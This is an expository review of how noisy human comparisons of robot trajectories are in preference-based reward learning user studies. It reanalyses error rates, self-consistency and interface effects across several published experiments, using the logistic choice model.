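# Human comparison noise in user studies of robot trajectory preferences

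## How robots learn from trajectory comparisons, and what counts as an error

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by having the person compare examples of its behavior. The robot shows two motions, on video or on the physical machine, and the person picks the better one. A program uses a series of these answers to estimate the person's reward function, a formula that scores every possible motion, and the robot then looks for motions that score highly. Two research groups independently introduced the approach in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

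The answers contain noise. People sometimes pick the motion they would like less on reflection, reverse their choice when they see the same pair again, or say they cannot choose, presumably mostly when the two motions are almost equally good. The amount of noise matters because a choice between two options gives the robot at most one bit of information, and a user study may collect only fifteen or thirty answers from each person.

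Researchers accept this drawback because the alternatives are harder for people. Writing a reward function by hand is hard even for engineers. Demonstrating a motion takes dexterity that judging two finished motions does not. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 participants steer a seven-jointed Fetch robot arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. People also do not always demonstrate what they would want from a machine. For example, some drivers want an autonomous car to be more timid than they are.

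### One round of learning

A trajectory, written ξ, is a robot's sequence of states and actions from start to finish; a segment is a short clip cut from one. The designer of the system first chooses some features, measurable properties of a trajectory that a person might care about. For the Fetch arm, which had to reach a goal past a box, Bıyık, Losey and their co-authors used the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the box. For a simulated car the features covered position in the lane, speed, heading and the closest approach to other vehicles. Φ(ξ) stands for the list of feature values of a trajectory, and ω for a list of weights, one per feature, that expresses how much this person cares about each. The reward is the weighted sum:

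R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ)

The robot has the features from the start but not the weights ω. It represents its uncertainty about ω as a belief, a probability distribution over possible weights.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows one round. Suppose only two features matter, clearance from the box and lowness of the gripper. Trajectory A keeps two units more clearance than trajectory B, while B stays two units lower. The robot considers two equally likely kinds of person: one with ω = (1, 0), who cares only about clearance, and one with ω = (0, 1), who cares only about lowness. A is better by 2 for the first person, and B is better by 2 for the second. This difference in reward is called the reward gap.

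The person picks A. Using Bayes' rule, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate ω by the chance that someone with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These updated probabilities become the belief for the next question. Real systems do the same with a large set of sampled weight vectors instead of two. The update requires a model of how people answer, including how often they answer wrongly.

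### The logistic choice rule

Nearly all of this work uses some version of one model. The probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where β, the rationality coefficient, sets how steeply the chance of picking the better trajectory rises with the reward gap. Take β = 1. At a gap of zero the person is tossing a coin. A gap of 0.2 gives 55% correct answers, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

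In the example above, the gap was 2 either way, so the answer "A" moves the belief from 50:50 to 88:12 in favor of the person who cares about clearance. With a gap of 0.2, the same answer would have moved it only to 55:45. Under the rule, a person who cares about lowness should still pick A about 12 times in 100 at a gap of 2, and the belief then shifts just as far in the wrong direction.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a gap of 0.2 at β = 10 gives 88% correct answers, the same as a gap of 2 at β = 1. Since the units of reward depend on how the designer scaled the features, neither a gap nor a β means much alone. A near-tied pair must therefore be defined as one whose gap is small compared with the noise in people's answers. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule without β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and adds β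 in an appendix as a parameter for how noisy the choices are. Estimating β from real answers is a separate problem.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes comparisons geometrically. With a reward of the form ω·Φ(ξ), each comparison divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, with the weights that favor A on one side and those that favor B on the other. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. If the person prefers the path around the rug, the answer counts against all the weights that reward walking on the rug. It doesn't change the estimate of the goal's weight, because both paths end at the goal. As β grows very large, the modeled person makes no errors, and the program can permanently discard the weights that favor the rejected path. With a finite β, those weights only become less probable, so later answers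 can restore them. A program that assumes too high a β will therefore treat a guess on a near-tied pair as firm evidence.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the rule's shape as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. This is a reasonable motivation, and psychologists and economists use the same model widely, but it remains an assumption about people who compare robot motions until someone tests it on them.

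Studies also differ in the answers they permit. A strict query forces the person to pick one of the trajectories. A weak preference query shows two trajectories and also allows the answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this answer with an additional parameter, the indifference threshold δ, which represents the smallest reward difference a person perceives. Answers can also come from a simulated user, a program that compares trajectories using a known reward function, with or without added errors. According to *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), the widely used benchmark B-Pref includes simulated users that choose stochastically, weigh some moments of a segment more than others, make accidental mistakes, skip questions or call close pairs equal.

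### Two ways to be nearly tied

The gap between A and B is ω·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)), and it can be small for two quite different reasons.

A comparison can be hard because the two trajectories hardly differ. The 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second, that asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. In the 2020 article, a car asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. A correct answer would rule out half of the remaining speeds, but nobody can see the difference, so the robot will get one only by luck. Such a pair is close for every viewer, whatever their weights.

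The other reason is that the trajectories differ plainly but the person's likes and dislikes cancel out. In the example of the arm and the box, suppose a third person cares about clearance and lowness equally, with ω = (0.7, 0.7). A gains 1.4 on clearance and loses 1.4 on lowness, so the gap is zero. Anyone can tell the two motions apart, and the person who cares only about clearance finds the choice easy at a gap of 2, but this third person is equally likely to choose either. No one can identify such pairs in advance without knowing ω, which is what the robot is trying to learn.

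Papers do not always distinguish between motions that are hard to tell apart and motions that people like equally. Bıyık and colleagues describe questions from the same selection method as "almost indistinguishable" in one figure and "almost equally good" in another. The distinction matters for what counts as an error. Someone who misses a real but tiny difference in speed has missed the right answer, but there is no right answer to miss when someone wavers between two motions they like equally. A slow replay or a marked keyframe might help people notice a small difference, but it cannot help them choose between motions they like equally.

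However, people watch videos and do not read feature values. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm picking up cans. One participant had not noticed a minor collision between a can and the table. Participants also said they would take contact force into account if they had the information, but it does not show on video. Two trajectories can therefore look alike even when their rewards are far apart, and a plot of errors against the reward gap will then show mistakes where the choice rule predicts almost none.

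### Counting errors when nobody knows the true reward

Under the choice rule, a person makes an error when they choose the trajectory with the lower reward. Counting errors requires the reward function, which is usually unknown for a real person. Studies therefore use three substitutes, which measure different things.

The first measure is the match rate, the share of people's answers that agree with a reward function supplied by the experimenter, who tells them in words what to look for. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) used 1.5-second segments from simulated running and walking robots, with 60 questions at each of several reward gaps, and found that the match rate fell as the gap shrank. *CLARIFY* (2025) uses nearly the same design, with 20 questions per gap in each of three runs. In both papers the authors did the labeling themselves and knew the tasks well, so the results may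 overstate how often ordinary users would match the reward function.

The weak point of a match rate is that participants get instructions in words, while their answers are checked against numerical rewards. For a four-legged walking robot, Mu and colleagues told labelers to look first at whether it stands upright, then at its speed, then at the height of its body, so speed counts only if the robots are equally upright. The reference is a sum of numerical rewards over the segment. Someone who follows the instructions exactly can disagree with such a sum, and the study would record a human error. The same problem could arise in the tabletop task in *CRED* (2026), where the preferred behavior was to avoid passing over electronics. The reference weights there are −2.0 for each point of the path above electronics, −0.1 for each above fruit or accessories, and −1.0 for path length. If two paths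 both avoid the electronics, the stated behavior gives a participant no reason to choose between them, though the weights may.

The reference may also be a poor account of what people want. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study in which five volunteers compared segments with the total reward of each displayed above the animation. In comparisons of the kind the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total, because a motion that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect to a person watching it. Five volunteers are too few to measure how often this happens, but their choices show that a mismatch with the reference need not be the person's mistake. The volunteers could also consult the totals when they did not know which segment was better, so the display may have inflated their agreement with the reference on near-tied pairs.

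Measuring self-consistency does not require a reference. The experimenter repeats some pairs that the person has already judged and records how often the answers match. Lyu and colleagues did this with 42 people, who each labeled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats without knowing how many repeats there were. The measure works for any preference, however odd, but it cannot detect a person who consistently applies the wrong criterion. A participant who overlooks the same collision twice counts as consistent, and so does one who always picks the left-hand video, provided the repeat keeps the videos on the same sides.

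A reversal can also reflect a justified change of mind rather than noise. One of the 12 people in the earlier interviews first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he thought the robot couldn't then grasp it. He changed his priorities after watching the robot push a can over and pick it up. If he had then been shown an earlier pair again, he might well have answered differently.

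The two percentages are also on different scales. If a person picks the better trajectory with probability p, and the two answers to a repeated pair are independent, the answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 79% at p = 0.88 and just over 50% at p = 0.55. A person who is right 88% of the time will therefore look less reliable on a self-consistency test than on a match-rate test of the same pairs. Memory can raise self-consistency, though, because someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it.

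The third substitute is to ask participants how hard each choice was. After every question, Bıyık and colleagues had participants rate the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7, and answer yes or no to "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?" Fifteen people did this for two simulated tasks and 12 for the physical arm, with 30 strict queries each. The 2020 article reports the same study again, so the two papers count once as evidence. The yes-or-no question identifies pairs that look alike, but it misses near-ties between visibly different motions, because a person torn between them will truthfully answer yes. The ease rating should reflect both kinds of near-tie but cannot separate them. Participants had ranked the features in plain language beforehand to help keep their preferences consistent, and people without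 that preparation may find the choices harder.

Self-reports are also limited because people cannot report what they failed to notice. When Lyu and colleagues asked participants whether they might have overlooked important details, the average answer was at the middle of the scale, which the researchers interpret as participants not knowing. Participants who used a plain interface were significantly less consistent than those who had extra information on screen, but the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence (4.8 and 5.3 out of 7). The researchers suspect overconfidence. With 21 people in each group, the comparison is a weak test, and it does not show whether more confident individuals were less consistent. It is still a reason not to assume that participants were right whenever they said they could tell.

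Simulated users need none of these substitutes, because their ω is known and a program can count their wrong answers exactly. Both papers by Bıyık and his co-authors report such counts, but only for simulated users. The people in those studies gave ratings of ease and reported whether they could tell the options apart, but nobody scored their choices as right or wrong.

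## Error rates as two trajectories get closer in reward

Under the logistic choice rule, people pick the worse trajectory almost half the time when the reward gap is tiny and almost never when it is large. Testing this on real people requires a reward function that participants can apply by eye and trajectory pairs with known reward gaps.

Mu and colleagues measured how often people chose the clip with the higher total reward at different reward gaps, to support the premise of S-EPOA, their method for finding pairs that people can easily tell apart. The clips came from DMControl, a widely used set of simulated movement tasks, and each lasted 50 time steps. With 60 labels at each gap, people chose the higher-reward clip less often as the gap shrank.

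The match rate probably does fall as two trajectories get closer in reward. The size of the fall, and how much of it comes from people failing to see a difference, are much less certain.

### What 60 labels can show

If a labeler is right with probability p and gives n independent answers, the measured match rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 60, the standard error is 0.052, which gives a 95% margin of about 10 percentage points on each side. A measured match rate of 80% is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 90%. Near 50% the margin grows to 13 points, so someone who is only guessing could score 60%.

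Comparisons between neighboring gaps are weaker still, because both rates are uncertain. If labelers score 90% at one gap and 80% at the next smaller one, the 95% interval for the difference is 10 points plus or minus 13, which includes zero. But a fall from 95% to 60% across the whole range of gaps would be far too large to explain by chance. The experiment can therefore establish that errors become more common as the gap shrinks, but it reveals little about the shape of the curve in between. Reducing the margin at 80% to 5 points would have required about 250 labels per gap.

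These margins are also valid only if the 60 answers are independent. The paper does not report how many of its authors did the labeling. If two of them judged the same pairs, or if many clips came from the same few trajectories, the real uncertainty is larger.

### When the instructions and the reward disagree

The labelers had tie-breaking rules that an ordinary user would not have. For the cheetah, a two-legged runner, they were to prefer the faster clip, or the one that covered more ground if the speeds were similar. Since all clips have the same length, ground covered is equivalent to average speed, though it may be easier to see. For the running walker, labelers were to consider uprightness first, then speed, then distance. Rules like these turn some "about equal" judgments into definite answers, which will match the reward only if the rules match it.

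The instructions differ from the reward in at least one respect. The cheetah instructions mention a speed threshold without giving its value, and add that faster is better. In the standard DMControl version of the task, the cheetah's reward rises in proportion to its speed up to 10 meters per second and then stays flat. A cheetah that is still learning to run seldom gets near that speed, so the mismatch should matter little there. It could matter more for the walking quadruped, whose standard threshold is only half a meter per second.

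Suppose one upright quadruped walks at 0.6 meters per second and another at 0.9. Both earn the full reward for speed, so a slight difference in tilt decides which clip has the higher total reward. A labeler who follows the instructions picks the faster robot, which has the higher total only about half the time.

Pairs of this kind have small reward gaps by construction, so they cluster at the low end of the plot. Some of the drop in the match rate may therefore come from the flat part of the reward rather than from eyesight. To separate the two causes, the experimenters could have scored the same answers twice, once against the reward and once against the written rules.

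The labelers' familiarity with the tasks would have the opposite effect, raising the match rate at every gap. But they also expected more errors at small gaps, because their method assumes this, and the paper describes no step to hide the gap from them.

### The same design with a way to skip

*CLARIFY* extends the result to robot arms. Three of S-EPOA's four authors also worked on it, so it is not an independent replication. It covers a walking biped and two robot-arm tasks, turning a dial and hammering in a nail, from Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation problems. The labelers, again the authors, judged pairs of trajectories at three reward gaps, and their accuracy rose with the gap. The gaps were 300, 100 and 10 for the arm tasks, and 30, 10 and 1 for the biped.

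The procedure also differed in that labelers could skip pairs they found unclear, so accuracy covers only the pairs they answered. The share of pairs answered also rose with the reward gap, so the smallest gaps, where errors are of most interest, have the fewest answers. If labelers skipped half of the 60 pairs at some gap, a measured accuracy of 80% there would have a margin of error of 14 points.

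The instructions also closely followed the reward function, so labelers judged trajectories in a way that most users of a household robot never will. On the dial task, labelers first compared how accurately the arm reached the dial, then how well the gripper had closed, and then how near the arm was to its target position. The instructions identify each criterion as a component of the reward.

Another experiment in the same paper gives actual error rates, but each rate covers pairs with different reward gaps. In each of three runs, labelers saw 100 pairs from the walking biped task selected by *CLARIFY*'s method and 100 selected by an older method called OPRL. They answered 63% of the *CLARIFY* pairs and were right on 87% of those. They answered 53% of the OPRL pairs and were right on 67% of those. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 9 percentage points for *CLARIFY* and 5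 for OPRL.

Labelers from the same team, working on the same task with the same instructions, made errors on 13% of answered pairs in one case and 33% in the other. A single "human error" rate for trajectory comparisons means little without a description of the pairs.

The 87% and 67% figures are also higher than they would have been if labelers had been required to answer every pair. If the labelers had guessed at random on each skipped pair, they would have been right about 73% and 59% of the time. These are rough estimates, since people who feel unsure may still do somewhat better than chance, but they are closer to what Mu and colleagues measured with strict queries.

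### Five people and a robot's posture

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, showed five participants the same 105 pairs of videos of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walking in simulation. Each participant saw the pairs in random order. A reference video at the top of the screen showed the robot at the desired height and level. Participants chose which of the two videos below it was closer to the reference, or pressed "Can't decide". They took about 7 seconds per answer on average.

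Here the reward is a formula for how far a robot is from the reference posture. Only two features count, body height (target 45 cm, out of a 40 cm range) and tilt (target 0°, out of a 20° range):

d = (|height − 45|/40 + |tilt|/20)/√2

A smaller d is better, and the gap between two videos is the difference between their values of d. The robots walked at five heights (29, 37, 45, 53 and 61 cm) and five tilts (−8°, −4°, 0°, 4° and 8°), which gives 25 postures. Each step away from the target, in height or in tilt, adds 0.14 to d. If the robots held these postures exactly, the only possible gaps were 0, 0.14, 0.28, 0.42 and 0.57.

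When the reward gap was small, participants pressed "Can't decide" on about 60% of the pairs, but nobody pressed it when the gap was above 0.4. When participants did choose a trajectory, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap, and always right at gaps above 0.3.

Accuracy above 80% on nearly tied pairs is far higher than the logistic rule predicts, which is close to 50%. The "Can't decide" button accounts for much of the difference. If participants choose a trajectory in 40% of the pairs and are right in 80% of those, guessing on the rest would bring their overall accuracy to about 62%.

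The perfect score at large gaps suggests a low lapse rate, which is the share of answers that people give at random whatever the reward gap. A high lapse rate would have produced some errors even on obvious pairs. But only 28 of the 300 pairs formed from 25 postures differ by three steps or more, so the perfect score rests on at most 140 answers from five people. Even with all 140, a true error rate of 2% would remain plausible, and so would a lapse rate of about 4%, since a random answer is right half the time. People in a short experiment may also be more attentive than someone who labels robot videos for hours.

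Many of the low-gap pairs in this study were easy to tell apart. For example, a level robot that stands 8 cm too high has the same d as a robot at the right height with a 4° tilt. The 60% therefore covers both near-ties that are easy to tell apart and near-ties that are hard to tell apart, a distinction that Kadokawa and colleagues also draw.

Some recorded errors may reflect participants' priorities rather than mistakes. Participants had to consider both features but could give either one priority, while the formula weights them equally. For example, the formula gives a higher reward to a level robot that is 8 cm too high than to one at the right height with an 8° tilt. A participant who cares mainly about height would choose the second, which the instructions allowed, but the analysis counts that answer as wrong. Such disagreements are less likely when the reward gap is large, so accuracy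 would rise with the gap even if everyone could see perfectly.

### A large crowd without an error rate

None of these experiments used many labelers, but *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) collected 2,678 labels from 109 volunteers in 13 countries. Most had no stated robotics background, and each spent about two minutes on the task. The volunteers looked at two images of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen and clicked on the one they judged closer to completing a sequence of opening a sliding cabinet, then a microwave, then a hinged cabinet. They could also click "I don't know".

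The paper does not report an error rate for ordinary users. The researchers had written a reward function for the same kitchen to generate artificial labels, so they could have scored the volunteers' answers against it. Instead, they compared how well the robot learned from each set of labels. It learned better from the volunteers' labels than from the artificial ones or from 1,670 labels by four annotators. The researchers suggest that the volunteers' answers may have carried more information than the simple reward function.

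That result is encouraging for crowdsourcing, but we can't infer an error rate from it. Torne and colleagues designed their method to tolerate wrong answers, so a robot could learn well even if many answers were wrong. To test this tolerance, they added varying amounts of noise to a simulated user in a simple navigation task. They chose those noise levels themselves, so the levels don't measure how often the 109 volunteers were wrong. The volunteers also compared still images, which don't show speed, smoothness or other differences in how a robot moves.

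### Logistic curve or threshold?

If the logistic rule is right, the share of correct answers should rise smoothly with the reward gap. Alternatively, there could be a sharp threshold, with people guessing below some gap and always answering correctly above it. Neither S-EPOA nor CLARIFY reports a fitted curve, and with so few gaps, a fit would not distinguish between the two patterns.

Sixty labels at each of the biped gaps in *CLARIFY* would not be enough to distinguish a logistic curve from a threshold. Suppose labelers without a skip option were right 80% of the time at a gap of 10. A logistic curve through that point has β ≈ 0.14 and predicts 53% correct at a gap of 1 and 98% at a gap of 30. A threshold somewhere between 1 and 30 predicts 50% at a gap of 1 and 100% at a gap of 30.

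Only the middle gap could provide evidence against a single sharp threshold, which predicts that labelers choose the higher-reward trajectory either 50% or 100% of the time. A rate of 80% there would rule out such a threshold, but not one that varies by person or kind of pair. If 60% of the pairs at that gap were above the labeler's threshold and the labeler guessed on the others, the rate would also be 80%.

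The same problem affects the *DAPPER* results. The share of undecided answers fell gradually as the gap grew, but this share is an average over five people, and sharp individual thresholds in different places would also produce a gradual average. Kadokawa and colleagues attribute the variation below 0.4 to individual ability. They gave their simulated annotators sharp cutoffs at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which is a reasonable range of difficulty levels but does not show that any participant had such a cutoff.

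A logistic curve is also compatible with their data. Reaching 98% correct at a gap of 0.42 requires β ≈ 9, which predicts 79% at 0.14 and 50% at zero. The estimate of 62% for low-gap pairs, which allows for guessing, lies between the last two. The measurements therefore support a rising curve but don't determine its shape. Determining the shape would require several gaps in the region where people are right 60% to 90% of the time, a few hundred strict queries at each gap, and a separate curve for every participant.

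### Why the gaps do not fit on one axis

Reward gaps can't be compared directly across the studies because each reward function has its own scale, so a single curve through all of them would be misleading. A gap of 10 was the smallest that *CLARIFY* tested on the hammer and the middle one on the biped, while the largest possible gap in the posture study was 0.57.

Dividing each reward gap by the largest possible one puts Metaworld and DMControl tasks on the same scale, but that scale has no fixed relation to what people can see. Metaworld rewards normally go up to 10 per step and DMControl rewards up to 1, so a 50-step clip can earn about 500 or 50 points. *CLARIFY*'s three gaps then come to 60%, 20% and 2% of the range in both kinds of task. A gap of 2% might be a visible wobble in a walking robot or a slight turn of a hammer that no viewer would notice.

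Even within one task, two pairs of clips with the same reward gap can differ in how hard they are to judge. A walker can lose 10 points by lying on the floor for the last 10 steps of a clip, which is easy to notice, or by earning 0.2 points less at every step because it is slightly too slow. The choice rule gives both pairs the same error rate. A match rate at a gap of 10 is an average over the pairs sampled, so another sample with the same gap could give a different rate.

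## How often people contradict their own earlier answers

In a 42-person study by Lyu and colleagues, participants changed their answer on roughly one in five pairs of robot videos when they judged the pair a second time. The study tested a labeling tool called FARPLS, and most participants knew little about robotics.

The videos showed a robot arm picking up one of six cans and putting it in a bin. Every attempt succeeded, so participants had to compare how the arm did the job. Thirty clips gave 435 possible pairs, and each participant judged 105 of them. After the first 15 pairs, and after every ten pairs from then on, the program repeated a randomly chosen earlier pair, which made ten repeats per participant.

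Half of the participants saw only the two videos and a progress bar. The other half used FARPLS, which adds buttons that replay key moments, such as a collision or pick-up, and small charts that show how unusual a clip is on some feature, such as the length of the arm's path. The first group matched its earlier answers on 79% of the repeats, and the FARPLS group on 89%. FARPLS users also took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds against 1,350, or about 16 seconds per answer against 12. As with confidence, the groups did not differ significantly in how mentally demanding they found the work.

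The p-value for the difference in consistency is 0.0046, apparently from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.009. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the gain is uncertain. With 21 people per group and standard deviations of 15 and 16 percentage points, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1 to 19 points.

Individual scores are even less precise, since each is based on only ten repeats. If everyone in the plain group had a true rate of 79%, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 13 points, close to the measured 15. The study therefore gives little evidence that some of these people were more consistent than others. In the FARPLS group, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points, but the actual figure was 16. The average there was 89%, so nobody could score more than 11 points above it, and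 a few people must have scored far below the rest.

### From contradictions to off-answers

A contradiction involves two answers, and usually only one of them is out of character. Call an answer an off-answer if it differs from the one the person would give most often on that pair. Let p be the chance that a person gives their usual answer. As before, two independent answers agree with probability

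c = p² + (1 − p)²

which solves to p = (1 + √(2c − 1))/2. An agreement rate of 0.79 gives p ≈ 0.88, and 0.89 gives p ≈ 0.94. On this calculation the plain group gave off-answers 12% of the time and the FARPLS group 6%. The uncertainty in the group averages carries over: the plain group's rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 17%, and the FARPLS group's from 2% to 10%.

The calculation treats every pair as equally hard, which makes the results too low. Suppose the plain group found 58% of the pairs easy and always answered them the same way, but answered the other 42% at random. They would contradict themselves on half of that 42%, or 21% of all pairs, as observed. Their average rate of off-answers would also be 21%, higher than the calculation gives, since half of their random answers count as off-answers.

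In general, let q = 1 − p be the chance of an off-answer on a given pair, with mean m and variance v across pairs. The contradiction rate is then

2m(1 − m) − 2v

For a fixed contradiction rate, the average m is higher when pairs vary more in difficulty. At a contradiction rate of 21%, the average m is lowest, at 12%, when all pairs are equally difficult. It cannot exceed the contradiction rate, because q is never more than one half and so 2q(1 − q) is never smaller than q. For the FARPLS group, the range is 6% to 11%.

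Real pairs certainly differ in difficulty, so the true rate of off-answers should be above the minimum. How far above depends on how the off-answers cluster, which also affects how much they mislead the robot. Off-answers do the most damage on pairs with a large reward gap, and some would fall there if they were spread evenly over all pairs. They do much less damage if they fall only on pairs whose two trajectories the person likes equally, provided the robot's model accounts for guessing on those pairs.

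Accounting for memory raises the estimate further. If participants recognized one repeat in five and gave the same answer again, all the contradictions would come from the other four fifths, and the minimum would rise from 12% to about 16% for the plain group and from 6% to 7% for the FARPLS group. Participants plausibly recognized some repeats, since about one in eight would come from the last five pairs if repeats were drawn at random from everything judged so far. But the typical repeat came some 30 pairs after the original, and the same 30 clips kept returning in new combinations, which makes any particular pair harder to recall.

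Changes of mind, by contrast, raise the noise estimate, because the formula counts even justified reversals as noise. The figures of 12% and 6% are therefore lower bounds only for people whose preferences don't change.

The number of permitted answers has little effect on the estimated rate. Lyu and colleagues score labels as 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that participants could also call a pair equal. If answers that differ from a participant's usual one split evenly between the other two options, the plain group's rate is 11.5% instead of 12%.

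The converted error rates can also be used to compare how much information the two groups gave for the time they spent. An answer with error rate q carries at most 1 − H(q) bits of information about the person's preference, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). At the minimum error rates, this maximum is about 0.47 bits per answer for the plain group and 0.68 for the slower FARPLS group. Per minute of labeling, the two groups are nearly equal, at 2.4 and 2.5 bits. FARPLS is clearly better when a study can ask only a fixed number of questions, but when labeling time is the limit, asking more questions with plain videos could be nearly as good.

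### Where the contradictions come from

Lyu and colleagues' earlier interviews with 12 other people suggest several causes. The interviewees had not judged any pair twice, so their accounts don't show how much each cause contributes.

Many participants were still working out what they wanted while they answered. Eight of the 12 knew too little about what the robot could do to settle on criteria that would cover new situations. Four had trouble judging what counted as a high or low value. Someone who has seen only a few clips cannot tell whether a path is long for this robot, so they cannot decide how much a long path should matter.

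Overlooked details also cause reversals, but only when a person notices something on one viewing and misses it on the other. In the main study, 18 of the 21 people in the plain group had ignored the arm's power usage and 14 had ignored contact force. Neither is visible on video, so neither is likely to explain many reversals. Features that people can see but don't always look for are more likely to explain them. Eight people had ignored the angle between gripper and can, and seven had ignored speed, while nobody had missed collisions altogether.

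Fatigue is another concern. Three of the 12 participants found the work boring and mentally exhausting, although it took only 15 minutes on average. Participants in the main study had to give 115 answers in a session of 90 to 120 minutes, including instructions and loading time.

If people contradict themselves mainly because they haven't settled on their criteria, they should mostly reverse answers from the start of the session. If fatigue is the main cause, contradictions should increase toward the end. Lyu and colleagues report consistency only as an average over the whole session, which can't show either pattern. Participants answered faster as the session went on, which the researchers attribute to growing familiarity, but fatigue can also make people hurry. With 21 people per group, the agreement rate at any one of the ten checks would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points,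 so even a check-by-check breakdown would have revealed only a large trend.

The program also chose repeats in a way that gave early answers extra weight. Any of the first 15 pairs could be repeated at any of the ten checks, but the last ten pairs could be repeated only at the final check. On average, the first 15 pairs would supply 35% of the repeats despite being only 14% of the pairs. The 79% therefore disproportionately reflects answers that people gave before they had settled on criteria. People who had already compared a few dozen clips might be more consistent, as long as they were not yet tired.

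### What else differed between the two groups

The FARPLS group differed from the plain group in at least three ways besides having keyframes and charts, so the ten-point gain cannot be confidently attributed to those two features.

The order of the pairs also differed between the groups. The plain group saw pairs at random. FARPLS sorted the clips into clusters of similar motions and began with pairs that introduced clusters the participant had not yet seen. It then chose pairs by several criteria, including how similar the clips were and how much earlier labelers had disagreed about them. Early pairs made up a large share of the repeats, so an easier start would raise the consistency score even if the keyframes had no effect. Later pairs may have lowered the score, since FARPLS users slowed down slightly at the end, possibly because the pairs had become harder.

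FARPLS also showed users a message after each repeated question. It praised them for being careful if their answer matched the original, and otherwise suggested a break and asked them to stay attentive. By the second repeat, every FARPLS user had seen at least one of these messages. Some may have realized that the program was checking them and tried to remember their earlier answers, which would improve the score without improving their judgment.

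With the charts, participants also spent about 40% longer on each answer. They spent part of that time reading the charts, but watching both videos twice without charts might also make people more consistent.

The comparison is good evidence that the components help when used together. The researchers propose removing them one at a time to find out which ones are responsible. A simpler check would be to give both groups the same ten repeated pairs, at the same points in the session, with no feedback.

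### The same pairs in a headset and on a screen

People also reverse their answers when the view changes. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge how a small wheeled robot drove past boxes and a standing person. Each person judged the same 25 pairs of trajectories three times: in a virtual-reality headset, on video from above, and on video from the standing person's viewpoint. They had to pick one trajectory from each pair, without replays. Agreement was 69.2% between the headset and the overhead video, 68.6% between the headset and the first-person video, and 67.0% between the two kinds of video.

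The researchers conclude that preferences change with the interface and that a study should stick to one. The advice is sensible, but the agreement rates don't establish that the interface changes preferences, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same view. The change of view would account for about ten points of disagreement if a second round in the same view had produced 79% agreement, as in the plain group of the can study, and for none if it had produced 69%. Ordinary noise would produce three nearly equal rates, but so would three equally strong interface effects.

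The direction of the reversals is better evidence for a real effect, because noise alone would not favor one direction. When participants changed their answer between headset and screen, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths on the screen, sometimes closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test this pattern for significance because they had not controlled how the trajectories in a pair differed.

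They also describe considerable variation among participants in how well their answers agreed across views, but this variation was well beyond chance only for the comparison between the two videos. The standard deviation there was 14.2 points, compared with 9.6 for the headset and the overhead video. With 25 pairs per person, chance alone would produce about 9.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked participants to choose suitable actions for a robot in described scenes, and had all of them answer the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice. It then gave more weight to participants who were more consistent, which favors someone with a single rigid rule over someone who tries to balance several considerations. Participants chose among actions rather than trajectories, so their consistency cannot be assumed to hold for trajectory comparisons.

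Some consistency figures in robotics papers describe AI models rather than people. In *Robots in the City* (2026), two AI models chose between pairs of street images with different robots or none. They repeated their choice in 81% and 82% of trials. These figures are close to the 79% from human labelers, but they aren't evidence of how consistent people are. When the researchers swapped the left and right images, agreement fell to 74% and 75%, which suggests that position influenced some of the choices. The same swap would be worth including in studies with people.

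### When people feel the motion

An exoskeleton is a motorized frame, worn on the body, that moves the wearer's legs or helps the wearer move them. The wearer compares two ways of walking by feel, one after the other, so the weaknesses of video do not apply. But comparable agreement rates for repeated pairs are hard to find, and the percentages that exoskeleton studies report usually measure something else.

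*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tested six people who had never worn an exoskeleton. Each tried 30 gaits and compared each one with the gait before. They could try a gait again before deciding, or state no preference, in which case the program recorded nothing. Then, without telling them that a new phase had begun, the researchers had them compare the gait the program predicted they would like best with each of four random ones. Participants preferred the predicted gait in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%). Four people chose it every time, one chose it three times out of four, and one chose it only once.

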